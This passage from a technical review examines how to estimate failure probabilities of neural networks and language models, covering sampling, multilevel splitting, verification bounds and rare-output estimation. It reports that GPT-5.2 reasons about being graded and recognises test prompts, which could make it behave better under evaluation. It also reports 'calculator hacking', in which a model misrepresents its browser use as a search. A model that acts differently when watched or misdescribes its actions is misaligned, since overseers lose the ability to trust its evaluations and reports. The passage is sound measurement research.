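| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

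In the Siemens example, weighting by usage raises the estimate from 0.0030 to 0.0049 because the errors lie near the middle of the square, where usage is heaviest. At 0.04 seconds per cell, the calculation takes about 42 minutes.

### When the network labels its own cells

In empty cells, the method checks the network against a label chosen by the network's own votes. If the network gives the same wrong label throughout an empty cell, the method records a misclassification rate of 0.

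For example, the original trip program fails with probability 0.095 under uniform usage. Suppose an assessor divides the square into the same 62,500 cells and has no labelled points. The program's output changes only along the line x + y = 1.1, so the method finds disagreement only in the 225 cells that this line cuts in half. The resulting estimate of the failure probability is 0.0018, about a fiftieth of the true value.

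Labelled points would correct the cells they fall in, but a few thousand points would leave most of the 62,500 cells empty. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule fails where the network does worse than random guessing. They suggest paying people to label such regions, but the regions are difficult to find.

This problem may explain why the estimates for all three sets of points are below the test error. Zhao and colleagues say the gap shows that the networks are robust. But they also assume that the data represent usage, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of P. For the sparse points, the test error is nearly ten times the cell estimate. If the cell estimate were right, a test set of just 50 points would produce an error rate of 8 per cent or more only about one time in a thousand.

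### Upper limits that don't match their formula

For a 97.5 per cent upper limit, Zhao and colleagues add 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate. In the Siemens example, they print an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper limit of 0.004899. The square root of that variance is 0.002, which would give a limit of 0.0088. The printed limit follows from the formula only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, not the variance.

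The other two sets of points have the same discrepancy. If the printed variances are variances, the limits should be 0.0156 instead of 0.008319 for the sparse points, and 0.0080 instead of 0.005252 for the dense ones. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a longer follow-up, reprints all three rows unchanged.

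If the column does contain standard deviations, the limits are arithmetically correct but too tight. The formula treats errors in different cells as independent, although a single data point affects the usage estimates of thousands of cells. It also does not account for the possibility that the network assigned the wrong label to an empty cell.

### Why the picture results are compromises

An MNIST picture has 784 brightness values, so dividing each value into two ranges would create about 10²³⁶ cells. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture to a few numbers and the other rebuilds an approximation from them. They compressed MNIST pictures to 8 numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures to 16, and divided the compressed space into cells.

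Even that leaves too many cells to test, so they tested only the most used ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported 0.43 and 6.74 seconds per cell, this takes about 20 and 43 hours. They recommend covering, for example, 99 per cent of usage and assuming that every remaining input fails, but their results don't include the share of usage that the tested cells cover. They also left out the variance, so the estimates for these two image datasets have no upper limits.

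The inputs the method generates also differ from real pictures. The method rebuilds pictures from the compressed space, which blurs some detail, and then adds small random changes to the brightness values. A camera would seldom produce this combination. The CIFAR-10 estimate of 0.234 and the test error of 0.085 therefore describe different input distributions, and the test error is the better estimate for a buyer whose pictures resemble the test set.

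### The follow-up and the underwater vehicle

Dong and colleagues replaced the most used cells with a random sample of neighbourhoods around the data points. They then averaged the neighbourhoods' misclassification rates, weighting each rate by the neighbourhood's estimated usage.

This estimate is described as unbiased, but it counts usage twice if the data come from actual use. Busy parts of the input domain supply more data points, and each of those points also gets a higher weight. Suppose two regions of equal size receive 80 and 20 per cent of usage, and the network misclassifies no inputs in the first and 10 per cent in the second. The true failure probability is 0.02. Out of 100 data points, 80 would have a weight of 4 and 20 would have a weight of 1, giving an estimate of only 0.0059.

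The double counting may partly explain why their MNIST estimate, 0.000474, is only a fiftieth of the test error. They tested 70,000 neighbourhoods, which matches the number of pictures in MNIST, and the network had trained on 60,000 of those pictures. It makes fewer errors on pictures it trained on, but that can't explain the whole gap. The reported training and test errors imply that it misclassifies about 0.8 per cent of all 70,000 pictures, which is still 16 times the estimate.

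For CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.315 for an ordinary network and 0.097 for an adversarially trained one. But the ordinary network had the lower test error, 0.085 against 0.163. An assessor choosing between the two networks first has to decide whether the random changes in the neighbourhoods resemble any that occur in use.

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its network has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. The researchers traced how misclassifying an object could lead the vehicle too close to the equipment, and built a fault tree, a diagram for calculating the probability of such an accident from the probabilities of its causes. The network's failure probability would be one input to that calculation.

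To estimate how much usage falls on misclassified inputs, the team compressed pictures with 196,608 values to 8 numbers and discarded any that showed more than one kind of object. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability, but on a real ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, it worsened ordinary detection so much that the estimate rose. The estimates cover only classification, although the vehicle also has to locate objects, detect them in time and track them. The team proposed basing the overall safety target on human divers and remote operators, but noted a lack of data on their performance.

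### Multilevel splitting for rare errors

Errors within one cell may be too rare for plain sampling to find. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability of such errors with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones.

A classifier gives every class a score and answers with the highest. Let s be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one, so an input is misclassified when s reaches 0. The procedure starts with, say, 10,000 random inputs from the neighbourhood of a picture and keeps the tenth with the highest s. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes s below the level just reached. The new inputs are a fresh sample from the part of the neighbourhood above that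 level. The computer again keeps the top tenth, and continues until the level reaches 0. The probability of an error is the product of the fractions kept,

P = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_K.

If the procedure keeps a tenth of the sample at each of six steps, and 30 per cent of the last sample is misclassified, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁷.

The random steps account for most of the computation. With 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps each, every new level takes 10 million runs of the network. Estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² takes about 110 million runs, and under ideal conditions the estimate is typically within about 10 per cent of the true value. Plain sampling would need roughly 100 trillion runs for the same precision.

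Webb and colleagues first tried this on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had proved that the network could violate 172 of 500 requirements. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with 10 billion samples and about 3 minutes per requirement. Both methods gave an estimate of 0 for the 328 requirements that the network could not violate.

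Splitting took a few minutes per picture on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with two layers of 256 neurons. On a network with about two million parameters, it took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour for plain sampling. The two methods gave closely matching estimates where errors were common enough for both to work.

Too few steps between levels leave the copies clustered around their starting points and bias the estimate. CIFAR-10 needed more steps than MNIST, and rarer errors also needed more. Repeated runs can agree closely and still share this bias, so a tester should double the number of steps and see whether the estimate changes. Splitting can also miss an isolated group of errors if s doesn't rise on the way to it. It can't help with a program like the trip program if the tester sees only "trip" or "no trip", because there are no intermediate levels.

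An estimate of 0 doesn't prove that there are no errors, because the procedure has to stop at some cut-off, which Webb and colleagues set at about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in one experiment. The result describes random changes to one picture, so it isn't a failure probability for the whole network. To obtain Nelson's P, an assessor still has to combine results from many neighbourhoods, weighted by usage, and compare the network's answers with true labels, which is the aim of the cell method.

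### Spending labels where errors are likely

Unlabelled pictures from actual use are often plentiful, so a team can run the network on all of them and then choose which ones to label. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to choose. In 2019, Zenan Li and co-authors used stratified sampling to make testing more efficient. In 2021, Antonio Guerriero and co-authors used clues about which inputs the network may have misclassified, to find many errors while keeping the overall estimate unbiased.

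The network's confidence is one possible clue to which inputs it misclassifies. Suppose it is unsure about 5 per cent of pictures and wrong on 40 per cent of those, and confident about the rest and wrong on 0.2 per cent of them. Its failure probability is then 0.0219. If the team labels 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, it will find about 22 errors, and its estimate will have a standard error of 0.0046. If the team instead labels 370 pictures the network is unsure about and 630 the network is confident about, and weights the two error rates by their shares of usage, it will find about 149 errors and the standard error will be 0.0021. Sampling from all pictures at random would take nearly 4,800 labels to reach that standard error.

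The savings depend on the network making more errors when its confidence is low. If errors are just as common among high-confidence answers, choosing low-confidence pictures gains nothing. High-confidence errors are also easy to miss. In the example, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of the 630 high-confidence pictures is misclassified. The usual formula would then treat the error rate in that group as exactly 0, although the true rate could be almost 0.5 per cent. A team that labels only low-confidence pictures can't estimate the failure probability.

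### Guaranteed bounds for networks with few inputs

Verification methods calculate a range that must contain the failure probability, instead of estimating it from a sample. They need a mathematical description of the input distribution and a formula for what counts as a failure.

In the trip program, if x and y are both between 0.50 and 0.55, then x + y must be between 1 and 1.1, so every input in that square fails. Dividing the whole domain into 400 squares of this size gives 19 where every input fails, 343 where every input works and 38 that contain both kinds. The failure probability must therefore be between 0.0475 and 0.1425. Dividing each of the 38 mixed squares into 25 smaller ones narrows the range to between 0.0855 and 0.1045, which contains the true value of 0.095.

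Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, calculate how much probability falls on a neural network's failing inputs. For each box of inputs, their method calculates limits on the network's outputs by tracking the range of possible values through the layers. If the limits show that the network works on the whole box or fails on the whole box, the method adds the box's probability to the working or failing total. Otherwise it splits the box, handling the most probable boxes first.

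They tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that help crewless aircraft avoid collisions. Each has 5 inputs and 6 layers of 50 neurons. The table shows how often three of them violate one safety requirement when all inputs are equally likely. The exact rates come from a slower method by Luca Marzari and co-authors, and the last column comes from their faster, statistical method.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | Bounds after 1 hour | Exact rate and time | 99.9% upper limit and time |
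|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
| 4,9 | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
| 5,8 | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

Boetius and colleagues used a desktop computer without a graphics processor, which was less powerful than the hardware used to compute the exact rates. For two of the three networks, their guaranteed upper bound after 10 seconds was already lower than the statistical limit.

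Plain sampling does better than either if certainty isn't required. A formula checks each output here, so nobody has to label the inputs by hand. With 100,000 random inputs, a tester would typically estimate the first network's rate at 1.43 per cent, plus or minus 0.07 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. This range is much narrower than the guaranteed one after an hour. The guaranteed range is still worth computing if a regulator won't accept even a small chance that the limit is wrong.

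Running time depends more on the number of inputs than on the size of the network. On problems based on US census data, Boetius and colleagues' method finished within 30 minutes with up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. With four inputs, increasing the network to 10,000 neurons made little difference, though they warn that the larger networks may not have been computing anything more complicated.

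Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, choose the splits more carefully. They sample points from an undecided box, keep mostly those near the boundary between right and wrong outputs, and fit a regression tree, a set of yes-or-no rules that divides the box along that boundary. They report that this is up to ten times as fast as basic splitting. For normally distributed inputs, they search only a region that contains nearly all the probability. If that region holds 99.999 per cent, the upper bound on the failure probability can't go below 0.00001.

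A guarantee also depends on the stated distribution. The method of Boetius and colleagues can use any distribution for which a computer can calculate the probability that an input falls in a box, including independent inputs and many kinds of dependent ones. The method in *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) requires inputs with a limited range. The method in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) needs only the mean and covariance of the random changes to an input. None of these methods can check whether the distribution matches actual use. Boetius and colleagues also do not account for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, which could matter for very small probabilities.

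### Verification for pictures

Splitting boxes is impractical for images because they contain too many values to split. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on the network's neurons instead. In the networks they study, each neuron leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Once the sign at every neuron is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. The method considers both signs for one neuron at a time until its bounds are tight enough.

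They asked whether a network would still classify a picture correctly at least 95 per cent of the time under slight random noise. Each problem had a two-minute limit on a fast graphics processor. The table compares the number of problems settled by the better of their two versions with the number settled by the box-splitting method of Boetius and colleagues.

| Problem | Input values | Splitting neurons | Splitting boxes |
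|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 48% | 92% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 100% | 23% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 57% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, largest convolutional network | 3,072 | 33% | 0% |

Splitting neurons extends verification to larger inputs but makes the result less certain. The regions it creates aren't boxes, and their probabilities are slow to calculate exactly, so Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by sampling. They report confidence above 99.99 per cent for nearly all problems. With a threshold of 95 per cent, a tester could get the same confidence by adding noise to a picture 180 times and finding that the answer never changes. For a threshold this loose, the simple test is the better choice unless the true rate of unchanged answers is close to 95 per cent.

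*SAVER* (2024) is a set of software tools for this kind of sampling. A user specifies a set of safe outputs and the minimum probability with which the network's output must fall in that set. If the network doesn't meet this requirement, the tools calculate how much larger the set would have to be for the network to meet it.

### Choosing a method

Plain random testing should come first, since it works for any number of inputs and makes the fewest assumptions. The other methods are useful when labels are too expensive, errors are too rare or the claim has to hold with certainty.

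| Method | Number of inputs | Labels needed | Result | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing labels by confidence | Any | Hundreds or thousands | Estimate with a confidence interval | No errors, or only one or two, among confident answers |
| Cell method | Two or three | Enough to reach most of the cells in use | Estimate; the published limits are unreliable | Result well below the error rate on fresh labelled data |
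| Multilevel splitting | Up to thousands | One per neighbourhood | Estimate for each neighbourhood | Result changes when the number of steps doubles |
| Splitting boxes | Up to about seven | None, but needs a formula for failure | Guaranteed bounds | Bounds stay far apart as time runs out |
| Splitting neurons | Up to thousands, on small networks | One per picture | Bounds, statistical if sampled | Problem still undecided at the time limit |

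For a controller with five sensor readings and a written safety requirement, an engineer can use random sampling to estimate the failure probability quickly and box splitting to compute a guaranteed range for it. If the estimate falls well outside that range, either one of the calculations is wrong or the two used different input distributions. For a picture classifier, labelled pictures from actual use are the best evidence of the overall failure probability. Splitting can show how sensitive individual answers are to noise, but those results can be included in the overall probability only if someone has measured how often that noise occurs.

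## Failure rates of language models over prompts

A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt (the text the model responds to) can therefore produce a good response on one run and a failure on the next, so the 0-or-1 marker y(i) no longer describes the prompt.

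As with ordinary programs that use random numbers, the solution is to replace y(i) with a fraction, here r(i), the probability that a response to prompt i fails. The failure probability is then the usage-weighted average of these:

P = p(1)r(1) + p(2)r(2) + … = Σ p(i)r(i).

If developers set the model to choose the most probable token every time, r(i) is 0 or 1 again and Nelson's original formula applies.

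Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a tester can miss by looking at only a single response. They sent 313 harmful requests to five small models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests, and another model graded the responses.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, most probable tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 random ones |
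|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models with the same failure probability P can differ in whether repeating a prompt fixes a failure. Suppose one model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, while another fails on one response in 1,000 whatever the prompt. P is 0.001 for both. If a prompt fails and is repeated, the first model will fail again, but the second will succeed 99.9% of the time.

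The difference also affects testing. If testers draw n prompts from usage and collect k responses to each, the variance of their estimate is V/n + W/(nk), where V is the variance of r(i) between prompts and W is the average of r(i)(1 − r(i)). Ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts estimate P as precisely as 10,000 independent tests for the second model, but only as precisely as 1,000 for the first. Testers don't know in advance which kind of model they have, so to estimate P they should use a new prompt for each response. One response to each of 10,000 prompts gives the precision of 10,000 independent tests for either model.

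### What counts as one prompt

A chat model's input is all the text it receives, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier messages in the conversation and any search results or files. Two prompts with the same meaning but different wording are therefore different inputs. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, r(i) often changed by several powers of ten. For Phi-4, the estimate for one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from about one in a million to 0.19. They picked the most harmful of the 25 versions, and their check with 10,000 samples could not have confirmed a figure as low as one in a million, but ordinary sampling agreed with the high estimates for the reworded requests.

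If each response counts as a run, the input includes the model's own earlier responses, so the usage distribution depends partly on the model, as it did for the planetary lander's software. If the whole conversation counts as a run, testers need someone to play the user. Angell and colleagues suggest a simulated user but did not test one.

Agents, which are models that act through software tools, are harder to test because their inputs include tool outputs that depend on changing files and websites. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used a second model to imitate the tools, working with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. A third model, given real and simulated continuations to compare, at first picked the simulated one as real only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the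 rate expected from guessing, once the second model had access to the original record, the code as it stood at the time, past tool outputs and read-only network services.

### Errors from the grader

People can't read a million responses, so the oracle is usually another language model. Suppose it catches a share a of the failures and wrongly flags a share b of the good responses. The rate it reports is

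M = aP + b(1 − P).

If P is 0.0001, a is 0.9 and b is 0.001, the reported rate M is about 0.0011, or about 11 times the true rate. Solving for P gives (M − b)/(a − b), but this correction is sensitive to small errors in b. If the team thinks b is 0.0009 instead of 0.001, its corrected estimate is about twice the true value.

Having people check every response the grader flags is safer. Among a million responses, they would read about 1,090 and find 90 real failures. The estimate is then 0.00009, and the remaining error comes from the ten failures the grader missed.

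Grading errors matter even more for figures like those in the last column of the table. If the grader wrongly flagged one good response in 10,000, a model that never failed would still appear to fail at least once in 10,000 tries on 63 per cent of the requests. Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9 per cent, so the grader can have wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of its good responses, if false alarms were equally likely on every request. Most of the other models' failures were therefore real, unless the grader was much less accurate on their responses.

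### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

At a failure probability of one in a million, 100 million uses a day produce about 100 failures a day. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports over 2.5 billion messages a day, which would mean about 2,500 daily failures at the same probability. Showing by random testing alone that the failure probability is no higher than one in a million would take about three million graded responses without a failure.

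In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to estimate these probabilities with fewer runs of the model. They used three tiny models, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most probable token, so only the prompts were random. They drew the prompts from eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish tokens or random fragments of computer code. A "failure" meant that the model produced a particular next token. For each model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion prompts to measure the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these with only 65,536 runs of the model. Even the measured values are rough at the lower end, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

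The most accurate methods searched for prompts likely to produce the chosen token, then weighted each by its density ratio. Another method recorded, for each run, the list of 512 numbers the model computes just before its output. It split each list into two uncorrelated parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turns n real runs into n² artificial ones. This method beat plain sampling but did worse than searching. It can err because uncorrelated parts may still depend on each other.

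Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits users who mainly worry about underestimating the risk. It is infinite when q is 0, as often happens when a search finds no failures, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know those probabilities in practice. They propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates. They also applied multilevel splitting to the model's internal numbers. It usually beat the recombination method when both kinds of error were penalized about equally, but recombination could do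 better when underestimates were penalized much more, because it tends to overestimate.

Searching can't work if failing prompts are practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to calculate if the codes are treated as random. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes an output that requires three independent conditions. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the output's probability, but estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million runs in total. Doing this for a real model requires understanding its internal workings. So far, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports beating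 sampling only on untrained networks.

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that single-token failures are unrealistic, since a developer could block the token. Later work mostly fixes the prompt and estimates r(i) over whole responses. Angell and colleagues shift the model's internal numbers to make harmful responses more common, then weight each response by its density ratio. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

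In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's weights instead, and tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For their simplest events, with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, 95 per cent of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. These estimates are imprecise by ordinary standards, but precise enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion.

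Two other methods do not require altering the model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly edits a response and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about one in 100,000, it found none. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many responses at once and regularly shifts computation to the unfinished ones that look most likely to fail.

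All four methods estimate r(i) for one prompt at a time, so testers still have to average the estimates over prompts drawn from usage to get P.

### Forecasting the worst prompts in a large deployment

That average can depend on prompts so rare that a test will probably miss them. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 fails half the time and the others never fail. P is then 0.000005, which means 500 failures a day if the model is used 100 million times a day. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99 per cent chance of including none of the prompts that fail, however many responses the testers collect for each prompt.

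In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such prompts from milder ones. They estimate r(i) for every test prompt, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln r) to the logarithm of the share of prompts with values at least that high. They then extend the line to rarer prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an r of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has an r of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts. The worst in 10,000 should then have an r of about 0.002, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.017.

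Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest r among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but some misses were far larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. When they fitted a bell curve to all the −ln(−ln r) values, instead of a line to the top ten, the average error was a factor of about 250, and the forecast was too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the line.

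They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of many prompts gets one response. By the product formula, this chance can be close to 1 even if no single prompt is likely to fail. When they used 1,000 test prompts to forecast for up to 500,000 deployment prompts, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

For most of these results, r was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that without sampling. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, the method correctly predicted whether the highest r would exceed 0.5 in 75 per cent of cases. The forecasts also work only if the worst prompts in the test are milder versions of the worst prompts in deployment. In the example where no other prompt ever fails, every tested r would be 0 and there would be no line to extend. The test prompts came from the same source as the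 deployment prompts, so the results don't show what happens when usage changes.

### Where the usage distribution comes from

Some companies that run chatbots publish summaries of their records of real usage. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, automatically classified a representative sample of conversations. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news article about the study, the sample contained 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025, all from adults on consumer plans. About 49 per cent of messages asked for information or advice, 40 per cent asked the model to do a task, and 11 per cent expressed something without asking for either.

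OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends this kind of record to September 2026. It leaves out business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so it probably underrepresents business and technical use.

Shares like these can serve as the weights of strata, but they don't determine which prompts to test within each stratum. Rewording a request can change its failure rate a thousandfold without changing its category, so testers need to draw real prompts at random.

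Williams and colleagues took this approach at OpenAI. They drew conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next response. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after the release they repeated the count on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business accounts, file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

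OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the real service.

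On average, the simulation was no more accurate than a simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better where forecasts matter most, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half. Because the same grader produced the forecasts and the later measurements, agreement between them doesn't show that either equals the true failure rate.

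Outsiders can estimate failure rates using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from 100,000 of these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Neither source helps with failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI gives as the limit of its method. A rate of one in a million would still mean thousands of failures a day.

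### What a benchmark rate describes

A failure rate measured on a benchmark applies to that fixed set of test questions. Williams and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading its work. It did so in 76 per cent of responses on a set of tests for cheating and in 0.12 per cent of responses in real traffic. Only the second figure estimates how often the model does this in use.

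A model can often recognise a test. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 identified 99 to 100 per cent of benchmark runs as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when a prompt looks like a test, r(i) is lower on the benchmark than on similar prompts in use, and weighting the results by topic won't correct this.

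Benchmarks of real prompts can mislead too. OpenAI keeps a set of "Challenging Prompts" that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates later changed by at least half, results on this set predicted the direction of change in 7 of 13 cases, which is about chance, while results on random traffic predicted it in 12 of the 13.

A benchmark rate can still help in calculating P, as the failure rate of one stratum. If a model fails on 5 per cent of a benchmark's harmful requests and such requests make up one in 10,000 prompts in use, they add 0.000005 to P. This works only if users' harmful requests are worded much like those in the benchmark. The benchmark remains useful for studying harmful requests, because a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain only about one.

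### When users change what they ask

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8 per cent of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. Suppose the share was 4 per cent before the release, and that responses fail on 20 in 100,000 of these requests and 2 in 100,000 of all others. The overall probability of failure would then have risen by a quarter, from 2.7 to 3.4 in 100,000.

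The number of failures can also grow while P stays the same. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50 per cent more messages a day six months after signing up and have tried twice as many kinds of task. At a constant P, they would see 50 per cent more failures a day. Users may also give up on requests that keep failing, which lowers P, or trust a better model with harder work, which raises it.

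So far, changes in usage seem to have only a modest effect on measured failure rates. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's period and from its own, and the rates differed by a factor of at most about 2.5. Developers can reduce the error from these changes by sampling the most recent traffic and reweighting it when they know how usage will shift.

This evidence covers only a few months and one series of similar models. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, the old conversations contain few or no prompts that ask for it, and developers have to collect them through a limited release. Attackers are harder to account for because they change their prompts in response to the model's defences.
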